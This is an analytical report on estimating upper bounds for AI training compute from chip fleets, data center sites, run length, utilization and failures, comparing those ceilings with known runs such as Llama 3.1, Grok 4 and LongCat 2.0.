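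Epoch AI fitted a trend to the records through May 2026 and found growth of 3.3 times per year, or a doubling every seven months. It expects each record to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time. When it varied the data to reflect such errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times per year. The trend implies about 1.46 million H100e at the end of November 2026, almost exactly the current estimate for Colossus 2.

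Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will reach 3.5 million H100e in November 2027 and that Meta's Hyperion will reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

More efficient chips account for part of the growth in computing power. The record for power capacity has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Applying that rate to computing power would make site ceilings too low.

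The largest fleets have grown at least as fast as the largest single site. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, slightly faster than the single-site record grew. An analyst who bases the bound on only the largest site therefore has to judge how likely the developer is to combine several sites for one run.

### Training across several sites

Data parallelism lets multiple sites work on a single run because they need to exchange gradients only once per step. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes a share of the batch proportional to its computing power. The sites then exchange gradients and make the same update to their copies. Within each site, the chips can use the other three methods over faster links.

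Sources disagree about how common it is to train a model across several campuses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both done so with large models. Epoch AI's analysis of record-holding sites calls clusters spanning several campuses uncommon and says developers have demonstrated them only below frontier scale. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a separate site. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings. Linking nearby buildings is much easier than linking distant regions.

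The same study mentions a test in which NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. It also quotes Microsoft's plan for a network "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). The NVIDIA test shows that long-distance training works, but Microsoft's statement describes a goal, not a completed run.

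Google's sites are the clearest case where a single-site ceiling is too low. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google clusters around Omaha and Columbus that each span several campuses. Epoch AI's estimates for Google's Columbus and New Albany sites total about 430,000 H100e in May 2026, compared with about 310,000 at Google's largest single site, in Pryor, Oklahoma.

Epoch AI examined a hypothetical training run that would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect the sites. Together they would hold about 3.7 million GPUs in GB200 racks and perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization.

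Epoch AI imagined training a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. To keep the slowdown below 5%, the sites would have to exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second per step.

The fiber's length alone accounts for 24 milliseconds of that. Moving the gradients in the remaining time requires about 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Even so, the network would be cheap compared with the rest of the project:

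| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Installing 4,800 km of fiber | $290 million |
| Network switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| **Network total** | **$410 million** |
| Data center construction | $90 billion |
| GB200 racks | $150 billion |

The weakest part of the calculation is the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, further increases do little to reduce the number of steps needed. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research showing that the critical batch size rises with the amount of training data. The largest batches used for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had only 63 million tokens.

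Other evidence suggests a smaller increase. *Power Lines* (2025) also finds that the critical batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens, and it cites an earlier formula fitted to a model with 302 million parameters. Extending that formula to 2,000 trillion tokens gives a critical batch size of about 360 million tokens. Each step would then take about 1.6 seconds, and exchanges of 220 milliseconds would lengthen the run by 14% if they didn't overlap with computation.

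*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size rose quickly early in training and then leveled off. The researchers still trained the smaller model in 43% fewer steps, with slightly better results, by starting with small batches and enlarging them.

If batches could not exceed 60 million tokens, the steps in Epoch AI's example would last 0.26 seconds and the exchanges would nearly double the length of the run. Faster links would shorten the exchanges, but the 24-millisecond delay would still add about 9% to the run. Even in this pessimistic case, the sites could do most of the work in the planned time if they overlapped communication with computation.

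Cost and speed are therefore poor reasons to rule out multi-site training. Its practical disadvantages are more failures, harder engineering and the need for permits in many jurisdictions. Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to spread out only when they couldn't find enough power in one place. It now puts two sites above a gigawatt of IT power, Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and New Carlisle at 1,037 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Larger sites reduce the need to combine them, but an outsider can't assume that a developer with several well-connected sites will train on only one.

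Some training work barely needs a fast network. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many possible answers and learns from the ones that score well. Cunningham notes that most of the time is spent generating answers, which separate copies of the model can do independently. Synthetic training data can be produced the same way. The European Commission counts compute for private synthetic data toward a model's total training compute, so scattered chips can add to that total even if they are never connected to the main cluster.

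Training methods that let sites exchange updates less often weaken site-based ceilings further.

The fleet ceiling is the safer upper limit on what a developer could do, although it leaves out any sites that outsiders have missed.

### The limits set by bandwidth and delay

Even a perfectly connected fleet can't divide a run indefinitely. Each chip's share of a matrix multiplication can be pictured as a block whose volume is proportional to the arithmetic the chip does and whose surface area is proportional to the data it must exchange. Halving every side cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold, so as developers add chips to the same job, communication takes up a larger share of each chip's time.

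Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that utilization starts to fall at around 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run on H100 servers with ordinary networking. Specialized high-bandwidth networks could raise that threshold to about 10^30. OpenAI's fleet ceiling was about 10^28 at the end of 2025, so assuming 35% utilization may be too generous for larger fleets. Adding chips would still help, because ten times as many chips would only roughly halve utilization.

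Delay sets a harder limit. A model must process its layers in order and finish one training step before starting the next, however many chips it has. Let L be the number of layers, τ the shortest time for one matrix multiplication and the associated communication, D the number of training tokens and b the batch size. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each layer needs two multiplications in each direction, and the run needs D/b steps. The minimum length of the run is therefore:

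T ≥ 4Lτ × D/b

With 100 layers and a τ of 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion steps, which can process 9×10^15 tokens in batches of 4 million. By the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest model would have about 430 trillion parameters, and training it would take roughly 2×10^31 FLOP. Doubling either the batch size or the length of the run would quadruple this limit, because the developer could train a model twice as large on twice as much data.

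In a 2024 study of limits to AI scaling, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of up to nine months could use at most 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. This estimate assumed that batch size could grow with the cube root of model size. With batches fixed at 60 million tokens, the range was slightly wider, from 2×10^30 to 2×10^32 FLOP.

The distance between data centers would not make the limit much tighter. In the same study's example, an 11,000 km loop of fiber links data centers across the United States, with a delay of 110 milliseconds per update. A 300-day run would have time for 240 million updates, enough for about 6×10^31 FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens.

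Researchers still cite limits of this size. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) gives 2×10^28 FLOP as the point where efficient scaling may end and 2×10^31 as the latency limit. But Epoch AI later assumed batches of 1.1 billion tokens, 18 times as large as batches of 60 million, which would raise the limit more than 300-fold if everything else stayed the same. Wider models with fewer layers would raise it too, though researchers know little about how far developers can take this without making the models worse.

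The exact value hardly matters for present ceilings, because even 3×10^30 FLOP is about 300 times what OpenAI's whole fleet could have done in 100 days at the end of 2025.

### Why mixed fleets do not simply add up

H100-equivalents let analysts add up different chips, but a single run needs those chips to work together. Mixing generations from one manufacturer is relatively easy if the developer gives slower chips less work. Suppose a run uses 100,000 H100s and 100,000 chips that are half as fast. If every chip gets an equal share of each batch, the H100s spend half their time waiting, and the run has the effective compute of 100,000 H100s instead of 150,000. Dividing the work in proportion to speed can recover most of that loss.

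Combining chips from different manufacturers is a bigger problem, and China's fleet is the main example. It includes chips from Nvidia, Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Kunlunxin and others. Cunningham explains that these use different software, communication systems and number formats, so developers can't simply join them into one tightly synchronized cluster. Chinese software platforms can assign separate jobs to different kinds of chips, but there is little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several vendors' hardware.

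Even Huawei's own chips don't all support the same number formats. DeepSeek trains its models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the Ascend 950 supports but the older 910C does not. The 910C can run finished DeepSeek models once they are converted to 8-bit integers, but for training it would probably have to use 16-bit numbers, which would halve its usable speed, as with the A100.

Rated speed can also overstate how much training a chip can do. A GB300's rated speed is about five times that of an Ascend 950DT, but Cunningham estimates that it delivers eight to ten times as much training. Converting 950DTs to H100e therefore exaggerates their training capacity by a factor of 1.6 to 2 relative to GB300s. Software explains some of these gaps. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites an assessment that AMD's MI300X was less useful than the H100 for large-scale training despite a higher rated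 speed.

These differences make China's estimated 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2026 a poor basis for a single-run ceiling. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's 2026 output will include 430,000 910Cs (roughly 320,000 H100e) and 320,000 950DTs (about 160,000 H100e). A company that obtained every 910C made that year would have only about 9% of the national total from these chips alone. It could add 910Cs from earlier years, but adding chips from other manufacturers would be much harder.

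Meituan's account of LongCat 2.0 suggests that large runs on one type of domestic chip are possible. Meituan trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, grouped into "superpods" of up to 48 machines with fast internal links, and divided the work in six ways. Meituan says the superpod network design increased training speed by about 30%.

A better method for China is to calculate a separate ceiling for each family of compatible chips and take the highest. Chips outside that family still matter because a developer can use them for experiments, evaluations and inference, leaving its largest uniform cluster free for training.

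## How long can a run last, and how much of the chips' rated speed does it get?

The last two factors in the formula, utilization and run length, depend on decisions and breakdowns inside the company. The ceilings so far mostly assume 35% utilization and a 100-day run. That utilization looks high for many current runs, and 100 days may be too short for the largest of them.

### How long leading runs last

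Epoch AI collected run lengths for 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. Training time grew about 1.4-fold per year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects the trend to end around May 2027, when runs reach 8.6 months, though the interval for that date spans August 2025 to September 2029. After that, compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

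Extrapolated back from May 2027, the trend implies that a leading run in December 2026 will last about seven and a half months. That is much longer than the two to four months that Erben and colleagues gave as the usual range in 2025, and few developers have disclosed runs close to that length. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, which develops open-weight models, spent 21.9 days on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It later spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning. But Beam is much smaller than the leading models, so it is weak evidence against the trend.

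### The longest run worth starting

The 8.6-month limit comes from an economic argument by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a developer must finish a model by a fixed date, and the resources it can get improve at a continuous rate g while it waits. A run of length T has to start T before the deadline, with resources that are worse by a factor of e^(−gT) than those available at the deadline. Its output is therefore proportional to:

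T × e^(−gT)

Starting earlier gives the developer more time but worse resources. The derivative is (1 − gT) × e^(−gT), which is zero when:

T = 1/g

The peak is broad. A run half as long as the optimum still achieves 82% of the maximum, and one twice as long achieves 74%. The argument therefore gives stronger grounds for ruling out five-year runs than for choosing between six months and nine.

g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI estimates that each year hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold. For hardware and budgets together, the table uses the 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports for the past year.

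| What improves while the developer waits | Growth per year | g | Longest run (1/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.35× | 0.30 | 40 months |
| Hardware and budgets | 2.6× | 0.96 | 12.6 months |
| Hardware and methods | 4.1× | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| Hardware, budgets and methods | 7.8× | 2.05 | 5.8 months |

The rate of improvement in methods is the least certain. Epoch AI's own interval is 2 to 6 times per year, while *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between about 3 and 4. At 4 times per year, the limit on run length from hardware and methods together falls from 8.6 to 7.1 months. At 2 times per year, it rises to about a year.

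The rows with budgets assume that a developer can use only the chips it had at the start, but in practice it can often add more. During reinforcement learning, Reflection made about five changes to the size of the cluster that updated its model, without losing progress. A developer that can add chips as its budget grows has no reason to wait for more money before starting, so the limit on raw computation goes back to 40 months. Its methods may still be fixed from the first day. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026, and their equation gives a limit of about 7 months at the growth rates above.

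### Who can ignore the limit?

Developers show little sign of planning this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the model on 95 past runs, the longest of which took six months. The average run used a type of GPU that was already two and a half years old. New chips arrive every year or two, so a delay of a few months usually gains nothing, and the chips used for a run remain useful for other work afterward. In a comment on the post, a member of Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly.

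The limit on run length is weakest for an actor that can't buy newer chips. If an embargo freezes a country's fleet, delaying a run brings no better hardware, and the number of operations grows in proportion to the run's length. A two-year run performs 7.3 times as many as a 100-day run. China is not quite in this position, because Huawei's chips are improving and some foreign ones still arrive. But a government that wanted one very large model, and had no competitor about to release a better one, could reasonably let a run continue long after a company would have stopped.

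Whether to include better methods depends on what the ceiling is for. They let a later run achieve more with each operation, but they don't change how many operations the chips can do. An analyst asking how capable a model could be by a certain date should include them. Someone checking compliance with a limit on raw FLOP, such as the EU's 10^25 threshold or the treaty limits that Shavit considers, should leave them out, because a developer could still exceed the limit by running old methods for two years.

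For a run that has already ended, dates narrow the range of possible lengths, because the run can't have started before the cluster opened. Multiplying today's fleet by the length of a long run overstates its compute, because many of the chips arrived after it began. If capacity grows 2.6-fold per year, a run that ended today after 260 days and used every chip as it arrived had, on average, only 73% of today's fleet.

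### Separating slow chips from stopped ones

Utilization, which engineers call model FLOP utilization or MFU, is:

U = (tokens processed per second × operations per token) / (N × F)

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) distinguishes model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays. GPU utilization can stay high while a chip waits for data from memory and does little arithmetic.

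U also leaves out repeated work. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward step. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GB200s in which counting this repeated work raised utilization from 26% to 33%, almost exactly the value from the hardware counters. An analyst estimating training compute without the repeated work needs the lower figure.

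A run also loses time when chips fail. Engineers use "goodput" for the share of elapsed time that goes into lasting progress. Calling this share P, the formula becomes:

C = N × F × U × P × T

The two losses together left Beam's pretraining with about 14% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed. Utilization was 21% when pretraining ran smoothly but averaged 18%, because the chips ran slowly for a while after each restart. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that Reflection kept, and 18% times 77% is about 14%.

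The model's size provides a check. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. That is 13% of what 6,144 chips could have done in 21.9 days at their rated speed. Measured against the 8-bit rating, the share would be half that. An outsider who counted racks would have overestimated the compute by more, because Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the rest as spares or for less important jobs.

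### Failures and restarts

Reflection restarted pretraining 103 times. The median restart took about 10 minutes, but the chips then took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it fully recovered. After engineers adjusted how the run detected failures and saved progress, the productive share of time rose from 73% to 92%.

More experienced developers have lost less time. Meta kept Llama 3 training productively more than 90% of the time on 16,000 GPUs, despite 466 interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Google spent 93.4% of its run for *Gemini 2.5* (2025) on computation, even across several data centers. When a group of chips failed, the others kept training, so an interruption delayed the run by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*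 (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

In theory the losses can be smaller still. A developer saves its progress at intervals of t, and each save takes c. If failures occur at a rate f, each one destroys half an interval's work on average, so the share of time lost is:

L = c/t + f × t/2

The best interval between checkpoints is √(2c/f), where c is the time it takes to save one and f is the failure rate. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* applies this formula to Llama 3.1 405B and estimates that saving every four minutes would lose 2.1% of training time. Meta's actual loss may have been several times larger, likely in part because the formula leaves out the time it takes to restart.

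Restarts make very large clusters difficult to use efficiently. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that Meta's training on 32,000 GPUs was productive 95% to 97% of the time. With 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 productive minutes out of 18, or 44%. Their new method restarts only the affected group of GPUs and raises the productive share to 80%.

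The 44% may be too pessimistic. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At eight GPUs per server, the same rate would mean a failure about every 50 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, and the run would still be productive 80% of the time even with full restarts. But Salpekar and colleagues cite production data for the 18 minutes between failures, so failures per server may become more frequent as clusters grow.

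### What lowers utilization?

Communication between chips is a major reason training runs fall short of the chips' rated speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this overhead at 10% to 15% with just 64 GPUs when the parameters are split among them, and adds 15% to 25% idle time for pipeline parallelism with four groups. Scattering a job at random around a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower.

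Later stages of training usually do worse than pretraining:

| Run and stage | Chips | Utilization | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, pretraining | 6,144 | 18% | 77% |
| Beam, texts of up to 32,000 tokens | not stated | 13.7% | 81% |
| Beam, texts of up to 512,000 tokens | not stated | 7.7% | 86% |
| EngGPT2, long texts | up to 512 | 14% | not stated |
| EngGPT2, mid-training | 64 | 8% | not stated |

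Some of the decline at Beam probably comes from how Reflection counts operations. It leaves out those that compare tokens with one another, which made up about 2% of the total in pretraining but take a larger share when texts are long. The *EngGPT2* (2026) report attributes its model's decline in utilization to longer sequences, less efficient division of the work and extra data processing. The model's utilization after mid-training stayed "well below 10%".

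In reinforcement learning, generating answers depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, and a few long answers can hold up all the other chips. In the systems that *TIDE* (2026) examined, idle and inefficient chips wasted 17% to 40% of GPU hours. Models that use tools also have to wait for them, which *JigsawRL* (2026) found can take more than half of the total time.

Reflection reduced the waiting by using some chips to generate answers while others updated the model, with four to five times as many chips generating as updating. If all of the roughly 10,500 GPUs ran for the full four weeks, reinforcement learning used more than twice as much chip time as pretraining. Applying a pretraining utilization rate to all of such a project would considerably overstate its compute.

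To estimate MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that pretraining gets 15% to 35% of the rated speed of H800s, which have the same rated speed as H100s but slower memory and links. They allow a 10% chance that the true value is below that range and a 10% chance that it is above. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5% to 20% but their appendix gives 1% to 10%, which shows how little people outside the companies know about the actual figure.

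Utilization across an entire fleet can be even lower. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* cites an internal memo putting xAI's utilization at about 11% across roughly 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a competitor called that very low but said most companies struggle to exceed 40%. Researchers use chips in bursts and then stop to study the results, so xAI's largest run may have had higher utilization than the fleet as a whole.

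### One fleet, four ceilings

The table applies these values to the earlier example of 100,000 H100s. It uses the chips' 16-bit rating because most of the measurements do. The low case uses Meta's 44% for productive time, and the high case uses Epoch AI's 8.6-month limit. The last column is for an actor with no newer chips to wait for.

| | Low | Middle | High | Two-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
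| Run length | 60 days | 100 days | 260 days | 730 days |
| Utilization | 15% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Productive time | 44% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Share of rated speed | 6.6% | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | **3.4×10^25** | **2.1×10^26** | **8.5×10^26** | **2.4×10^27** |

Even if the number of chips is known exactly, the high case for training compute is 25 times the low one. Run length contributes a factor of 4.3, utilization 2.7 and productive time 2.2. If the three vary independently, a more realistic range is about sevenfold. Epoch AI's typical uncertainty about chip sales is smaller, at a factor of 1.5 either way, or a 2.3-fold range.

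Even the high case isn't a strict maximum, since 60% utilization or 8-bit training could raise it further.

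## How far below the ceiling do real runs fall?

The best-known training runs have all fallen below their developers' practical ceilings, by factors ranging from about two to about forty. This factor, called the headroom, is the ceiling divided by the compute of the developer's largest known run. To make developers comparable, the ceilings below all assume 100 days, 35% utilization and 8-bit numbers, which gives about 6×10^21 FLOP per H100e.

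Part of the headroom comes from chips the developer used for something else. The rest comes from runs that were shorter or less efficient than assumed.

### Ceilings and runs at seven developers

Llama 3.1 405B is the best-documented case. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s, using 3.8×10^25 FLOP. By the end of 2024, Meta owned 829,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI, and about 562,000 of these were running. The division that built Llama could use about 248,000, and Meta needed the others mainly to recommend posts and advertisements. The headroom is a factor of 131 if the ceiling counts every chip Meta owned, 88 if it counts only those running, and 39 if it counts only those the Llama division could use.

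The last figure is the fairest, but the division's share of Meta's chips is partly a guess, and the interval on that share puts the figure anywhere from 20 to 76. The year-end chip count is also too late for a model that came out in July. If Meta's fleet grew all year at the pace Epoch AI estimates for the last quarter, the division would have had a little under half as many chips in the middle of the year as at the end, and the headroom would have been about 18.

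OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute behind GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Three rough comparisons put it somewhere between 1.5×10^26 and 5×10^26 FLOP:

- Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26 and suggests that GPT-4.5 could be of comparable scale.
- OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites. At 35% utilization and 16-bit precision, that is about 2×10^25 FLOP. OpenAI had usually multiplied compute by 100 with each full GPT generation, so half a generation would mean ten times as much, or 2×10^26.
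- Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that xAI spent around $500 million on training Grok 4 and that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. At similar prices, GPT-4.5 would come in just under Grok 4's 5×10^26.

OpenAI had about 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so its ceiling was 2.3×10^27 FLOP and its headroom was a factor of 5 to 15. But its power capacity had tripled during the year. If its computing power grew at the same pace and the run took place in the middle of 2024, OpenAI had a little under 60% of its year-end computing power at the time, and the headroom was only a factor of about 3 to 9.

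The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is weaker still. Epoch AI labels it speculative and extrapolates from Anthropic's smaller models to get a range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 FLOP. Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so its headroom was about 8, with a range of 6 to 25.

xAI came closest to its ceiling. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5×10^26 FLOP and still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026. xAI had about 203,000 H100e at the end of 2024, nearly all of them at Colossus 1, so its ceiling was 1.2×10^27 and its headroom only 2.4. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, calls them dubious, and notes other estimates closer to 10^26. The ceiling can't settle the matter, because 10^27 would have needed 82% of it.

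The best available figures for models released in late 2025 are guesses. In the post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a commentator guesses that Google and Anthropic sized Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 for 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4, or about 2×10^26 to 5×10^26. The commentator thinks the developers may have added reinforcement learning on a similar scale, which would roughly halve the headroom in the table.

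The table uses year-end 2024 fleets for models released by July 2025. For later models, it uses mid-2025 fleets, interpolated between Epoch AI's year-end estimates. It also includes two Chinese models from 2026.

| Run | Released | Capacity at the time (H100e) | Practical ceiling (FLOP) | Estimated run (FLOP) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 248,000 | 1.5×10^27 | 3.8×10^25 | 39 |
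| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 384,000 | 2.3×10^27 | 1.5–5×10^26 (rough) | 5–15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 209,000 | 1.3×10^27 | 1.5×10^26 (speculative) | 8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 203,000 | 1.2×10^27 | 5×10^26 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 820,000 | 4.9×10^27 | Less than GPT-4.5 | About 10 or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 810,000 | 4.9×10^27 | 2–5×10^26 (commentator's guess) | 10–24 |
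| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 500,000 | 3.0×10^27 | 2–5×10^26 (commentator's guess) | 6–15 |
| LongCat 2.0 | June 2026 | 19,000 (one cluster) | 1.1×10^26 | 1.0×10^25 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 2.2×10^25 (assumed token count) | Unknown |

The typical headroom is around ten. Dividing each ceiling by ten gives a figure within about a factor of four of every numerical estimate in the table. This rule of thumb is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than you would expect from nine rows. Only Llama 3.1 405B and LongCat 2.0 have disclosed figures for both parameters and training tokens. Some of the other estimates, including the commentator's, which assumes 100,000 H100s, start from guesses about the hardware, so they can't independently test a ceiling that also comes from hardware.

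### LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is a useful test because outsiders can estimate its compute without knowing anything about the chips. In Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the page on which the company introduced the model, it gives 1.6 trillion parameters in total, about 48 billion active for each token, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. The usual formula is then:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0×10^25 FLOP

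LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model, so only the active parameters count. Cunningham puts these at 33 to 56 billion, depending on how hard the text is. An analyst who used all 1.6 trillion parameters would get 3.4×10^26 FLOP, which is 33 times too high. A hardware ceiling would expose this error, because a cluster of roughly 19,000 H100e could have done at most 3.2×10^26 operations in 100 days, even with every chip running at full 8-bit speed throughout.

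To estimate how long the run took, Cunningham assumed that Meituan used chips similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B and got 30% utilization, the figure Huawei had reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Cunningham also assumed that 40% to 75% of the elapsed time was productive. The central estimate was 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. At the chip speed implied by 19,000 H100e, the run would have taken 28 days if 75% of the time was productive and 52 days if 40% was.

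Meituan's own account is only a loose check on Cunningham's estimate of about 41 million accelerator-hours. In a version of its page published before it released the model's weights, the company says pretraining took "millions of accelerator-hours". Fewer than ten million would have required chip utilization above 70%, far higher than reported for any large run, so Meituan must have meant tens of millions.

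An earlier Meituan model makes a run of about a month more believable. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) says the company trained that model on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. The model has an average of 27 billion active parameters, so training took about 3.2×10^24 FLOP, a third of what LongCat 2.0 needed.

The number and type of chips are less certain than the model's size. The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* gives 50,000 chips, but XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that Meituan's official material doesn't name the chip or give the total. Other reports give figures of up to 60,000, which would shorten the run to about 28 days.

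Many commentators think the chips were Ascend 910Cs, which are about twice as fast as 910Bs. With 50,000 of those, the cluster would have had about 37,000 H100e, and the headroom would double to 22. Cunningham rules out the 910C because Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes, while a 910C has 128. However, the 910C theory is based on a figure of 64 gigabytes per die, and each 910C contains two dies. If the 50,000 figure refers to dies, the cluster had 25,000 910Cs and about the same computing power as Cunningham estimated.

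On Cunningham's assumptions, all the headroom comes from the way the run went, because every chip in the count was working on it:

| | Ceiling | LongCat 2.0 (estimated) | Contribution to headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length | 100 days | 33 days | 3.0× |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit | 2.0× |
| Utilization, including lost time | 35% | 19% | 1.9× |
| **Total** | | | **11×** |

The 16-bit entry is inferred from the limits of older Ascend chips. The utilization looks reasonable, since XYZ Labs relays a report that Meituan reached over 30% before allowing for lost time. Run length matters most, and it can't be determined from a chip count.

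### Kimi K3 and its unknown token count

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). It sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts.

Moonshot hasn't said how much text it used. Cunningham borrowed LongCat's 35 trillion tokens as a working assumption and estimated about 2.4×10^25 FLOP. The usual formula gives slightly less:

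6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2×10^25 FLOP

The difference between the two results is much smaller than the uncertainty in the number of tokens. If Moonshot had used 70 trillion tokens, the total would be 4.4×10^25.

There is no good public count of Moonshot's chips, so its headroom can't be calculated, but the formula can be used to estimate how many chips the run needed. At 35% utilization with 8-bit numbers, about 3,700 H100e could perform the run's estimated 2.2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Even if Cunningham's token count is only half the true number, 7,400 would be enough, or about 0.2% of the 3.5 million H100e that China may have by the end of 2026.

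Cunningham's estimates for particular chips are more cautious because they allow for failures. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could finish a run of this size in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s might need only five days. Moonshot still seems to keep Nvidia chips for its most important training.

Moonshot's K3 probably took less compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B, a far weaker model from two years earlier. It probably took about a quarter of the 10^26 FLOP at which the former US executive order required developers to report a model. A ceiling on Moonshot's compute would therefore have been a poor guide to how good its next model could be.

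### Does knowing the cluster help?

Knowing the size of Meta's training cluster would have given a much tighter bound. The 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B had a practical ceiling of 9.6×10^25 FLOP, only 2.5 times the compute of the run. Most of that gap comes from the number format, because Meta trained the model in 16 bits, which halves the ceiling to 4.8×10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilization, the run would have taken 79 days instead of the 100 the ceiling assumes.

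Almost all of xAI's chips were in one cluster. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips by February 2025, which gives the same headroom of 2.4. If xAI trained Grok 4 on only the first 100,000, the headroom was 1.2. A cluster ceiling can still be ten times too high when a run is short and inefficient, as LongCat's was.

A cluster built for training can also be larger than the run that uses it. In late 2024 Meta assembled 100,000 H100s that it said would train frontier models. According to Epoch AI, Meta used only 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025. An analyst who knew that run's exact length and utilization would still have set the ceiling about three times too high by assuming it used the whole cluster.

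So ceilings for known clusters are usually much tighter, but analysts seldom learn the cluster's size in time. Outsiders know that Meta used 16,000 chips because Meta published an account of the run. That account also gives the number of parameters and training tokens, which allow a much better estimate than any chip count. Before a run, analysts normally have to work from the developer's whole fleet or its largest site.

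### The run that would have tied up half of OpenAI's chips

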